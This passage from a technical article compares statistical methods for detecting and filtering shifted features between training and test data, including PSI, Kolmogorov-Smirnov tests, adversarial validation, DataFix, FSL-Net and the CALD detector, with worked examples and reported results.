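If the same patients appear in both samples, their means tend to rise and fall together, so adding the variances overstates the error. The analyst can instead compare each patient's later readings with that patient's earlier ones.

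The filter also needs care with rare categories. It can be applied to a feature coded as 0 or 1 because the feature's mean is the share of ones. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 training patients have a rare condition, a share of 0.1%. The training interval runs from 0.04% to 0.16%, so a test set of 1,000 passes only if it contains exactly one such patient. If the true share is still 0.1%, this happens 37% of the time. Even a two-sample test can fail if it estimates each sample's variance separately. A test set with no cases, also 37% likely, has an estimated variance of zero, so the difference appears to be more than three standard errors. Fisher's exact test avoids this problem because it works directly with the counts.

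### The corrected filter

Adding the test sample's error to the training interval turns it into a prediction interval, which has a stated chance of containing the mean of a future sample. Contini and colleagues give an example in which 100 people have a mean blood concentration of 80 parts per million, with a variance of 225, and the laboratory plans to test 200 more. The variance of the first mean is 225/100, or 2.25, and the variance of the second is 225/200, or 1.125. They sum to 3.375, and the square root, 1.84, is the standard error of the difference. Multiplying by 1.98, the value for a sample of 100, gives an interval from 76.35 to 83.65. The confidence interval for the first mean is narrower, from about 77.0 to 83.0. In Spence and Stanley's simulations, 95% prediction intervals contained between 94.7% and 95.3% of later means at every combination of sample sizes.

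A prediction interval uses the first sample's standard deviation for both samples because the second has not been collected yet. A filter already has the test data, so it should use the test data's standard deviation for the test sample. Suppose a feature's mean stays the same but its standard deviation doubles in the test data. With 10,000 training rows and 1,000 test rows, the test mean would fall outside a 95% prediction interval 31% of the time, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the mean had moved.

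For K features with independent rows, the corrected filter works as follows:

1. Calculate the effect size, d = (test mean − training mean) / s_train, where s_train is the training standard deviation.
2. Calculate z = (test mean − training mean) / √(s_train²/n_train + s_test²/n_test), and its two-sided p-value.
3. Flag the feature if the p-value is below 0.05/K and d is at least 0.1 in either direction.

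In the opening example, with a standard deviation of 15 years in the test data too, age has an effect size of 0.03, a z of 1.0 and a p-value of 0.31, so it is not flagged.

The minimum of 0.1 is only an example, because the effect of a shift depends on the model. In a linear model whose prediction rises by 10 units for each standard deviation of a feature, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves the average prediction by 1 unit. An analyst can decide how much change in predictions is acceptable and set each feature's minimum from that.

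The sample size determines whether significance or the minimum difference is the stricter condition. With 200 features, 10,000 training rows and 1,000 test rows, a difference must exceed 0.12 standard deviations to be significant, so the minimum of 0.1 has no effect. Above about 1,550 test rows, some differences below 0.1 become significant, and the minimum excludes them. With millions of rows, even very small differences are significant, so the minimum almost alone determines which differences count.

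Some monitoring systems already combine the two conditions. *Harbormaster* (2026), which looks for anomalies in shipping data, reports drift in a feature if its PSI is at least 0.25, or if its PSI is at least 0.1 and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value below 0.05. The 0.25 threshold applies without a significance test, which is risky with little data. For an unshifted feature with ten bins and 50 rows in each sample, Ba's large-sample formula gives an average PSI of about 0.36, which is above the threshold.

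### Alternatives to Bonferroni

Pullu and colleagues note that the Bonferroni correction quickly loses power as the number of features grows. Ba suggests the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for monitoring many features. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no more than 0.05 × k/K, where k is its position in the list and K is the number of features, and flags that feature and all those before it. For independent tests, this keeps the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged features to at most 5%. Suppose the four smallest p-values among 200 features are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0006 and 0.02, and the rest are larger than 0.05. Bonferroni flags only one feature, because its threshold is 0.00025. Benjamini–Hochberg flags three, because the limit for the third p-value is 0.00075. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an analyst who will investigate each flagged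 feature, while Bonferroni is safer if software deletes them automatically.

Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when features are correlated. If a table records weight in both kilograms and pounds, the two columns can only raise a false alarm together, but Bonferroni counts them as two separate tests. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, set the threshold from the data instead. They split the training data at random 100 times, ran the shift test on each split and used the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values as the threshold. For a filter, the analyst can use the 5% quantile of the smallest p-value across all features in each split. The most accurate detector in their experiments on 21 data sets used such a threshold, but it also combined two kinds of test, so this result does not show how much the threshold helped. Data with several rows per patient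 or customer need grouped splits here too, or the threshold will be too lenient.

No correction for multiple tests helps when a column differs for reasons unrelated to the model. Pullu and colleagues tested an online shop's table of 137.5 million rows and raised an alarm whenever any column's Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was significant after a Bonferroni correction. Columns that resembled identifiers always triggered the alarm, even in data with no simulated drift, so the false alarm rate was 100%.

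### Features that the filter does not flag

A feature that passes may still have shifted. Suppose there are 200 features, 10,000 training rows and 1,000 test rows, and one feature's test mean is 0.08 standard deviations above its training mean. The Bonferroni-corrected interval for the true shift runs from −0.04 to 0.20, so the true shift could plausibly be zero or twice the minimum of 0.1. With a million rows in each sample and an observed difference of 0.01, the interval would run from 0.005 to 0.015, which would indicate that the mean had shifted, but by far less than the minimum. Reporting this interval for each feature lets readers distinguish shifts that are known to be small from those that can't be estimated precisely because the test set is too small.

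## Other ways to score the shift of a feature

An analyst can score the difference between a feature's whole training and test distributions instead of comparing their means. Other methods use all the features together, which also reveals changes in the correlations between them but makes it harder to tell which feature is responsible.

### The population stability index

The PSI divides a feature's values into bins and compares how the two samples fill them. If q is a bin's share of the training rows and p is its share of the test rows, then

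PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over the bins. Both factors always have the same sign, so no bin makes a negative contribution.

Suppose 50% of training patients are under 40, 30% are between 40 and 60, and 20% are older. In the test data the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The youngest group contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, the middle group contributes nothing, and the oldest contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5), or 0.041. These add up to a PSI of 0.063.

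According to its documentation, Feature-engine's *DropHighPSIFeatures*, which drops features by their PSI, gives a different result if the two samples are swapped. The PSI formula itself gives the same value either way, because both of its factors change sign. The result changes only because the software sets the bin edges from one of the samples.

The usual thresholds come from Edward Lewis, who introduced the index in a 1994 book on credit scoring. In his example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 may mean that the bank has to rebuild its model. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues object that Lewis did not link these numbers to a particular size of shift or to sampling error.

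If a feature follows a bell curve and only its mean moves, its PSI with many narrow bins is roughly the square of that move, measured in standard deviations. A PSI of 0.25 corresponds to a move of half a standard deviation, or 7.5 years for patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 15 years. A move of 0.1 standard deviations gives a PSI of only 0.01.

### How much PSI comes from chance

Two samples from the same population never fill the bins identically, so their PSI is above zero. When p and q are close, ln(p/q) is about (p − q)/q, and each bin contributes about (p − q)²/q. With n training rows and m test rows, the variance of p − q is q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by q leaves (1 − q)(1/n + 1/m). The shares add up to 1, so the sum over all the bins is

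average PSI without a shift ≈ (bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

*Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) studies how the index behaves in samples and gives an approximation based on the chi-square distribution, which describes sums of squared random errors. Feature-engine can use this approximation to automatically set a threshold that only one unshifted feature in 1,000 should exceed. The table applies the approximation to ten bins.

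| Training and test rows | Average PSI without a shift | Exceeded by 5% of unshifted features | Exceeded by 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 and 100 | 0.091 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 and 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| A million each | 0.000018 | 0.000034 | 0.000056 |

With 100 test rows, about 36% of unshifted features would have a PSI above 0.10, the lower customary threshold. With 1,000 test rows, a feature could move by 0.3 standard deviations and stay below that threshold. An example in Feature-engine's documentation splits 500 rows of random numbers into sets of 300 and 200. Chance alone gives the five features without an added shift PSI values from 0.068 to 0.170. With ten bins, the formula predicts an average of 0.075.

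The chi-square approximation underestimates how often the PSI is large by chance in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several sizes and compared them with a known reference distribution, so only the new sample varied by chance. With 50 rows and ten equal bins, the PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples without any shift, compared with 18.7% under the approximation. With 100 rows, the figures were 0.86% and 0.30%.

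They also simulated a shift with a true PSI of 0.1. The measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. They regard the result for the larger samples as a failure to detect the shift. But a large sample should give a PSI near 0.1, so the result is a failure only if a shift of 0.1 matters to the model.

Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any bin's share has changed by more than a tolerable amount. The tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows, so in a large sample the test can still flag shifts that are statistically significant but small. For 10,000 customers in 20 equal bins, that tolerance is about 15 customers per bin, or 0.15 percentage points. A fixed tolerance, like the minimum effect size in the corrected filter, would avoid flagging such small shifts.

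Empty bins cause a separate problem, because the PSI is infinite if one sample has no rows in a bin where the other has some (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). Programs avoid this by skipping the bin or replacing the zero with a small number, and the result depends on which they do.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

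The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every value x, the analyst finds the shares of training rows and of test rows at or below x. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between these two shares. In the age example, the share of patients under 40 falls from 50% to 40%, so D is at least 0.10.

In large samples, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). With 10,000 training rows and 1,000 test rows, the limit is 0.045, or 0.070 after a Bonferroni correction for 200 features. The test would therefore flag age, although its PSI of 0.063 counts as no change by the usual thresholds.

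The test is less sensitive than a comparison of means when only the mean moves. Shifting a bell curve by 0.1 standard deviations produces a gap of 0.04, which is below the limit even without a correction. But the gap is 0.16 if the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same, and about 0.5 if the software replaces a missing blood test with the training mean for every patient.

Like any significance test, it flags very small shifts in very large samples. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% male, with 100,000 customers in each sample. Their simulation gives a p-value of 0.15%, but it treats the original 50% as exact. If both samples vary by chance, the p-value is about 2.5%, which would not be significant after correcting for even three features. The problem therefore begins at larger samples than their example suggests.

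The test also requires values with a natural order. A bank may record whether a customer applied at a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. If the shares of these channels change by +5, −5, +5 and −5 percentage points, D is 0.05. Listing the two growing channels first raises D to 0.10, although the data are the same. A chi-square test and the PSI avoid this problem because neither uses the order. For a numerical feature, ignoring the order loses information, because the PSI does not depend on whether patients moved to a neighbouring age group or a distant one.

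### False alarms over thirty days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared five ways of detecting shift on the Adult data, a census table with 14 features that researchers use to predict income. For each simulated day, Singh drew a random batch of rows from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. Singh simulated 30 days for each batch size and repeated the runs with five random seeds.

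The PSI raised an alarm at 0.2, with ten bins meant to hold equal numbers of rows. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used a 5% significance level. The adversarial detector was a classifier trained to distinguish the day's batch from the reference data, and it raised an alarm at an AUC of 0.6. The other two detectors compare all features at once. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar rows are within each sample with how similar they are between the samples. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) directly estimates the difference between the two probability densities.

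The table gives the average number of days with an alarm. Its last row shows the number that the chi-square approximation predicts for the PSI if any one of 14 independent features can trigger the alarm.

| Rows per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
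| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| PSI, predicted from chance | 29.9 | 6.8 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

The approximation correctly predicts an alarm almost every day at 50 rows, but the experiment produced far more alarms than predicted at 100, 150 and 200. The approximation understates the chance of an alarm in small samples, but this explains only part of the difference. Even tripling each feature's chance of an alarm would raise the prediction at 100 rows to only about 16 days, well short of the 29 in the experiment.

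Rare values are a likely cause of the rest. Singh turned categories into numbers before binning them, and equal bins are impossible when one value covers most of the rows. Rare bins raise the PSI most when they are empty. A bin with 2% of the reference rows is empty in 13% of batches of 100 rows. If a program replaces the zero with 0.01%, that one bin adds 0.11 to the PSI, more than half of the alarm threshold. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) also names rare bins as a source of false alarms, but its example, a group that grows from 0.1% to 0.5% of bad borrowers, adds only 0.006.

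The Kolmogorov–Smirnov results are harder to accept because they show fewer false alarms than expected. Testing 14 independent features at the 5% level should raise at least one false alarm on about 15 of 30 days, compared with 1.5 days for a single feature. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced the false alarms, but the detailed results with and without it are identical at every batch size. Singh also gives the corrected level as 0.007, when 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The uncorrected runs may already have included some correction. The experiment shows that a fixed PSI threshold is unusable for small batches, but it doesn't show how much better the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would be if both methods used the same rule for combining features.

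Singh then raised the ages in the data gradually over ten days, with 200 rows a day. When the full shift was 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the shifted days, the PSI on 84%, LSDD on 74% and the adversarial classifier on 46%. MMD never raised one, which shows that a detector with few false alarms can miss every real shift. When the full shift was five years, the PSI did best with 40%, followed by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 30%.

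### Adversarial validation

Adversarial validation turns the search for shift into an ordinary prediction problem. It works as follows:

1. Remove the outcome, dates, row numbers and identifiers, then combine the training and test rows in one table.
2. Add a new label, 0 for training rows and 1 for test rows.
3. Fit a classifier to predict this label, using cross-validation so that it scores only rows it did not learn from.
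4. Calculate the AUC. A value near 0.5 means that the classifier found no difference between the samples.
5. If the AUC is above a chosen threshold, rank the features by how much they helped the classifier. Remove the most telling one and return to step 3.

The first four steps test for a shift, and the fifth turns the test into a shift filter. Engineers at Uber used such a filter in models for choosing which users to target.

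The FastML blog post *Adversarial validation, part one* applies the first four steps to customer data from Santander, a bank. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.498 and a random forest of 100 decision trees had an AUC of 0.4995, so neither could distinguish the training data from the test data. The validation scores for the original task were then a fair guide to the test scores. The random forest had an AUC of 0.753 on the validation data and 0.744 on the test data.

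An AUC above 0.5 can still be due to chance. Without a shift, its standard error on n training and m test rows is about √((n + m + 1)/(12nm)). This is 0.058 for 50 training and 50 test rows, and 0.010 for 10,000 training and 1,000 test rows. An AUC of 0.55 is therefore strong evidence of a shift in the larger dataset but unremarkable in the smaller one.

If a feature follows a bell curve and its mean moves by d standard deviations, the best possible classifier using that feature alone has an AUC of Φ(d/√2), which is 0.53 for d = 0.1. Small shifts add up when a classifier can use many features. If 20 independent features have each moved by 0.1, the AUC is 0.62. A loop that removes features until the AUC falls below 0.6 would remove eight of them, although they have moved no further than the 12 it keeps. A threshold on the joint AUC is therefore not the same as a limit on each feature's shift.

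### Software that drops features automatically

Several programs run filters of this kind. AutoX's *feature selection* includes the simple loop, which removes the most important feature while the AUC exceeds 0.6.

Hypernets, another Python library, works in two stages, according to yangjian's *Source code for hypernets.tabular.drift_detection*. The first stage fits a separate classifier to each feature and drops those with an AUC above 0.7. The second stage uses all the remaining features and drops the most important 10% in each round. It stops when the AUC is 0.55 or less, or when only ten features remain.

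In its first stage, Hypernets saves time by using only the first rows of each sample when a table exceeds a size limit. If the rows are sorted from oldest to newest, the comparison leaves out the most recent drift.

Driverless AI, a commercial program from H2O, is much more cautious. According to *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*, the default threshold is an AUC of 0.999 for a single feature. The automatic setting turns off dropping for time series, which is sensible because useful features in a time series often drift.

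The last column of the table below shows how far the mean of one bell-shaped feature would have to move, with everything else unchanged, to reach each threshold.

| Program | Default rule for dropping | Move needed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-engine | PSI of the feature above 0.25 | 0.5 |
| AutoX | Most important feature, while the joint AUC is above 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Hypernets, first stage | AUC of the feature above 0.7 | 0.74 |
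| Hypernets, second stage | Most important 10%, while the joint AUC is above 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Driverless AI | AUC of the feature above 0.999 | 4.4 |

The strictest default threshold flags a shift about 25 times smaller than the most lenient one does. These thresholds don't depend on the outcome the model predicts, so they don't measure whether a shift does harm.

### How correlated features share or hide blame

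A classifier's ranking of features is unreliable when the features are correlated. Suppose two thermometers on the same machine have a correlation of 0.9, and both readings rise by half a standard deviation because the room is warmer. The classifier's AUC is 0.642 with both thermometers and 0.638 with either one alone, because they carry nearly the same information. A random forest tends to divide the importance between them, so a third feature with a smaller shift may rank above both.

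Now suppose that only thermometer A has a fault, which raises its readings by half a standard deviation. A alone gives an AUC of 0.638 and B alone gives 0.5, but together they give 0.79, because a large difference between the readings reveals the fault. The best linear classifier gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −0.9. A filter that scores features by the size of these weights would score A and B almost equally, although B has not changed. If B ranked first, the filter would remove the working thermometer.

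Checking each feature on its own solves the second case, but it would miss a fault that broke the relationship between A and B without changing the distribution of A's readings.

### Conditional tests

Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, study a network of sensors in which an attacker controls some of the readings. The attacker can replay a sensor's old data, so its values look normal on their own, but can't make them agree with sensors outside the attacker's control. The researchers therefore test whether each feature's distribution given all the other features has changed.

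Conditioning can also separate a cause of shift from its effects. If a hospital's patients become older, their blood pressure rises too, and testing each feature separately flags both. But if patients of each age have the same blood pressure as before, a conditional test does not flag blood pressure. It still flags age, because patients with a given blood pressure are now older on average.

Estimating a separate conditional distribution for every feature is slow, so Kulinski and colleagues found a shortcut. The joint density of the features splits into two parts:

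log p(x) = log p(xⱼ | other features) + log p(other features)

The second part does not depend on xⱼ, so the joint and conditional log densities have the same slope in the direction of xⱼ. The analyst can therefore fit one joint density model to each sample, calculate the slopes for all features in one pass, and compare them between the samples.

Kulinski and colleagues tested this on 25 simulated sensors, where an attacker might have shuffled the values of one sensor. When the other sensors carried a moderate amount of information about the attacked one (a mutual information of 0.2), the slope method found the right sensor in 96% of attacks, and 93% of its detections were correct. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests of single sensors found essentially none, as expected, since shuffling leaves each sensor's own distribution unchanged. When the mutual information was only 0.01, the slope method found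 the right sensor in 13% of attacks, because a sensor nearly independent of the others has almost no relationship with them for shuffling to break.

A fault in one feature also changes the conditional distributions of the features that depend on it. In the thermometer example, once A stops following B, the distribution of B given A changes as much as the distribution of A given B. With only two features, it is impossible to tell which is at fault. Kulinski and colleagues therefore name only the feature with the largest change, or the few with the largest changes if they know how many to look for. With three attacked sensors, they found between 50% and 81% of them at the same level of mutual information, depending on how the sensors were connected.

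The method did much worse on real data that drifted over time. On records of household energy use, gas sensors and deaths from COVID-19, it raised an alarm in every case, with or without an attack. The researchers then increased the threshold to allow for normal differences between stretches of clean data, and detection fell to 9%, 2% and 0% of attacks. When they shuffled the rows to remove the drift, the same procedure detected 96%, 100% and 83%. This matters for shift filters because a test set from a later period usually contains natural drift as well as any faults.

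### DataFix and FSL-Net

*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023) introduced DataFix, which improves on the simple adversarial loop. DataFix trains a random forest to separate the two samples and converts the forest's accuracy into an estimate of the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the forest correctly classifies 60% of the rows in each sample, the estimate is 2 × 0.60 − 1, or 0.2.

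The program then removes the most important features, taking more of them when the distance is large, and fits a new forest. It repeats this until the distance is 0.02 or less, half of the features are gone, or a round removes nothing. Finally, it finds the round after which removing more features barely reduced the distance, and restores the features it removed after that. This step matters because 0.02 is a very strict limit. With 1,000 rows in each sample and no shift, the estimated distance would exceed 0.02 by chance nearly one time in five.

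Barrabés and colleagues split real data sets in half at random and corrupted 5%, 10% or 25% of the features in one half. They did this in ten ways, such as adding noise, reversing values or shuffling a column. They scored each method by its F-1 score, which combines the share of corrupted features it found with the share of its detections that were correct. DataFix did best on nine of the ten kinds of corruption, even though they told four of its competitors how many features to look for. Methods that check one feature at a time did well when the corruption changed a feature's own distribution, but failed completely when it changed only its correlations with other features.

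DataFix is slow on large tables because it fits many forests. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) introduces FSL-Net, a neural network that avoids this because it has already been trained on 1,350 other data sets with artificial shifts. It summarises each sample, compares the summaries and gives each feature a probability of having shifted, without training on the new data.

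On the same benchmark, FSL-Net had a mean F-1 of 0.894, similar to DataFix, and was about 36 times faster on average. On a table of dog DNA with 198,473 features, it took 12 minutes, compared with nine hours for DataFix. Much of its accuracy comes from the learned comparison. Applying simple thresholds to means, histograms and similar statistics gave an F-1 of 0.307, while giving those statistics to the network raised it to 0.710. FSL-Net did worse than DataFix on very small changes, such as noise that moved each value by a few percent of the feature's range.

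Both tools assume that the unshifted features match perfectly between the samples. The benchmark guarantees this by splitting every table at random before corrupting it. In a test set collected later, most features may have drifted a little, and there may be no small group whose removal makes the samples match. The results with conditional tests suggest that accuracy could fall sharply then, so the benchmark scores are best read as evidence of how well the tools find faults, such as a broken sensor or a changed unit.

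### Separate tests or a joint one

Before these tools existed, Rabanser and colleagues compared separate tests with joint ones. They used images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, and altered the test images in ways that included adding noise, rotating them and removing part of one class. The comparison measured whether each method detected a shift, not whether it identified the feature responsible. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected.

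| Method | 100 test images | 1,000 test images | 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each pixel | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on all pixels together | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier that separates training from test images | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each output of the existing model | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The separate tests did about as well as the joint one, despite a strict Bonferroni correction for the number of pixels. The classifier was weak with few images, partly because it needed half of them for training. These results do not contradict those of DataFix, because noise and rotation change the distribution of individual pixels. Separate tests fail when only the correlations between features change, and none of the shifts was of that kind.

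The best method tested whether the distributions of an existing model's predicted class probabilities had changed, without examining the features themselves. This takes little compute and focuses on changes that affect the model's output. But it can't identify the feature responsible, so it is more useful for detecting a shift than for choosing which features to remove.

Tests of single features are the best starting point for an analyst who must judge individual features. They need few rows, their false alarm rate is easy to control, and each result applies to one feature. Adversarial validation is a useful second check. If the AUC stays clearly above 0.5 after the analyst removes the flagged features in a trial run, the remaining features differ between training and test data in ways that the separate tests missed. Repeated random splits of the training data give a safer threshold than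 any software default.

| Method | Detects | Misses | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | Changes in the shares of bins or categories | Changes within a bin or in correlations | Well-filled bins and a threshold that depends on sample size |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Changes in a feature's location, spread or shape | Changes in correlations | Ordered values and a correction for the number of features |
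| Adversarial validation | Any difference that the classifier can learn | Small shifts when there are few rows | Removal of dates and identifiers, and caution in assigning blame |
| Conditional tests | Features that no longer agree with the others | Broken features that were nearly independent of the rest | A good model of the joint distribution and little natural drift |
| DataFix | Corrupted features, including those with changed correlations | Some subtle faults in categorical features | Mostly unshifted features, and hours of computing for the largest tables |
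| FSL-Net | Much the same faults as DataFix, but faster | Very small changes | Mostly unshifted features and the pretrained network |
| Test of the model's outputs | Shifts that change the distribution of predictions | Which feature is responsible | A fitted model |

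## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A shift is harmful if it lowers a model's accuracy by more than a margin the user sets, and harmless otherwise. The tests described so far measure how far features have moved, which alone does not determine whether accuracy falls.

### Why the size of a shift does not give its harm

Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%. The overall error rate rises from 8% to 12.5%. The PSI for age is 0.42, well above the usual threshold of 0.25. If the model had been wrong for 8% of patients in both groups, the PSI would have been the same, but the error rate would have stayed at 8%. With the original error rates, a fall in the share of older patients from 50% to 20% would also have had the same PSI, but it would have lowered the overall error rate.

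Under covariate shift, the change in a fixed model's error rate is the product of two numbers. The first is the share of cases that moved, which is the total variation distance between the samples. The second is the model's average error rate where cases became more common, minus its average error rate where they became rarer. In the example, 30% of cases moved from a group with 5% errors to one with 20%, so the change is 30% × 15%, or 4.5 points. A shift score reflects only the first number, but that number still limits the harm, because moving 30% of cases can't raise the error rate by more than 30 points.

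### Detectors that alarm at everything

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested how well detectors separate harmful shifts from benign ones, using two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 data sets. Seven were ordinary tables, and the other seven were images or texts that another network had turned into columns of numbers. Each data set had a natural split between training and test data. In one, the model learned to predict income from men's census records and was tested on women's. In another, it learned to identify forest types at low altitude and was tested above 3,000 metres.

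The shifts' effects on TabPFN's accuracy varied widely. Accuracy on the income data rose from 82% to 91%, while accuracy on the forest data fell from 90% to 7%. The researchers called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which made seven shifts harmful and seven benign.

They compared their detector, CALD, with 15 existing ones. Each detector examined batches of 128 unlabeled test rows, with its threshold set to give false alarms on about 5% of unshifted batches. For some of these detectors, the table shows average results over the seven data sets of each kind. A good detector would have high values in both columns.

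| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |
| Classifier that separates training from test rows | 89% | 9% |
| Distance to the nearest training rows | 86% | 14% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's internal features | 90% | 37% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the predicted probabilities | 88% | 47% |
| Model's average confidence | 95% | 45% |
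| GradOrth, which compares rows with the main directions of the training data | 76% | 64% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

The first three detectors compare inputs, represented by the model's internal features, and ignore labels and predictions. They caught most harmful shifts but also raised an alarm on more than 80% of batches with a benign shift. The classifier is a form of adversarial validation, so an analyst who uses adversarial validation to decide whether a model is still safe should expect many unnecessary alarms. Tests on the predicted probabilities, which did best in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison of shift detectors, still raised an alarm on about half of the benign batches.

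The line at 4.8 points comes from sampling error. With 1,280 rows in each sample, a larger drop would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if accuracy had not changed. With 10,000 rows in each, the line would be at 1.7 points. If the measured drops stayed the same in these larger samples, four of the seven benign shifts, with drops of 2.8 to 4.5 points, would be classed as harmful. Some of CALD's false alarms would then count as correct, and some of the shifts it correctly ignored would count as misses. A bank that loses money on every wrong decision might care about a drop of 3 points, so users should base the margin on how much harm errors cause, then collect enough rows to detect a drop of that size.

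### How CALD works

CALD stands for Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement. It tests whether a model can change its predictions for a new batch without losing accuracy on familiar cases:

1. Set aside a small "anchor" set of labelled rows from the training population.
2. Record the model's predictions for an unlabelled batch of new rows.
3. Adjust the model's final layers in 50 small steps, with two aims: correct answers on the anchor set, and answers on the new batch that differ from the recorded ones.
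4. Measure the loss on the anchor set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 50 batches that have not shifted, and raise an alarm if the new batch's loss is lower than about 95% of theirs.

If the new batch resembles the anchor set, the two aims conflict, because any adjustment that reverses the predictions for the batch also spoils those for the anchor set. The anchor loss therefore stays high. If the batch lies in a different region, the adjustments interfere less with the anchor predictions, and the anchor loss falls further. When the researchers removed the second aim, detection was no better than guessing on all five data sets they tried.

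CALD with TabICL had the best overall results in the table, but it was only modestly better than the model's average confidence. Both caught the same share of harmful shifts, but CALD with TabICL raised no alarm on 57% of benign batches, compared with 45% for average confidence. CALD with TabPFN caught fewer harmful shifts than average confidence did and raised no alarm on about the same share of benign batches. It detected only 19% of shifted batches of tissue images from a new hospital, although accuracy there had fallen by 8.9 points.

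The researchers also chose CALD's learning rate for each data set using data they knew had shifted, which a user couldn't do. A single fixed rate gave nearly the same average result, but with TabICL it lowered the AUC for detecting shift in one set of photographs from 0.996 to 0.769.

CALD failed most clearly on hospital readmissions, where the model learned from emergency admissions and then made predictions for planned ones. TabPFN's accuracy rose by 2.3 points, yet CALD raised an alarm on 92% of batches with TabPFN and on all of them with TabICL. CALD also nearly always raised an alarm on a bank's telephone sales records from before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

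### The mistake region

Nguyen and colleagues explain these alarms with an identity:

change in error rate = average over the training population of (r − 1) × ℓ

Here r is a case's frequency in the test data divided by its frequency in the training data, and ℓ is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The mistake region is the set of cases with ℓ = 1.

In the age example, r is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger ones. Errors on older patients and errors on younger patients each make up 4% of all training cases. The change is therefore 4% × 1.5 − 4% × 0.375, or 4.5 points, as before. The 92% of cases that the model gets right do not appear in the sum, but they affect CALD and every other detector that compares inputs, so a shift among these cases can set off an alarm without any loss of accuracy.

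The researchers conclude from this that no monitor that works only with features can match harm perfectly. The identity rules out perfect detectors among those that react to any change in the inputs. It doesn't rule out estimating harm under pure covariate shift, because the labelled training data show how often the model errs on each kind of case, and an analyst can weight those error rates by how common each kind is in the test data. The estimate fails where the training data have no similar cases, which the test inputs can reveal. It also fails where the outcome's dependence on the features has changed, and test inputs can't reveal that.

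### Confidence as a sign of harm

A classifier's own probabilities can show where the mistake region is without labels. If the classifier is well calibrated, its predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. In the age example, average confidence would fall from 92% to 87.5%, matching the fall in accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues tried adding this signal to CALD, so that it raised an alarm only when anchor loss was low and confidence had dropped. They used TabPFN with a fixed learning rate and counted one data set twice because they had encoded its images in two ways. The results for each signal alone are as informative as the results for the two combined.

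| Rule for an alarm | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD | 80% | 50% |
| Drop in confidence | 97% | 76% |
| Both | 77% | 83% |

The drop in confidence did better than CALD on both counts and doesn't require adjusting the model. It also avoided false alarms much better than the similar measure in the main comparison, probably because the main comparison set the direction of each existing detector to suit the data, so an unusual rise in confidence could also trigger an alarm. On the census data, where accuracy had improved, the main comparison's confidence detector always raised an alarm, but the version that looks only for drops never did. An analyst who monitors confidence should therefore look only for drops.

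This signal's reliability depends on how well the model is calibrated. An overconfident model can remain confident while it makes more mistakes, and a harmless shift can reduce confidence. In the bank's sales records, confidence fell so sharply that the rule always raised an alarm.

### Estimating the drop in accuracy

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn such signals into a test with a stated margin. Their method judges a whole model on a new data set, unlike a shift filter, which judges features. It works as follows:

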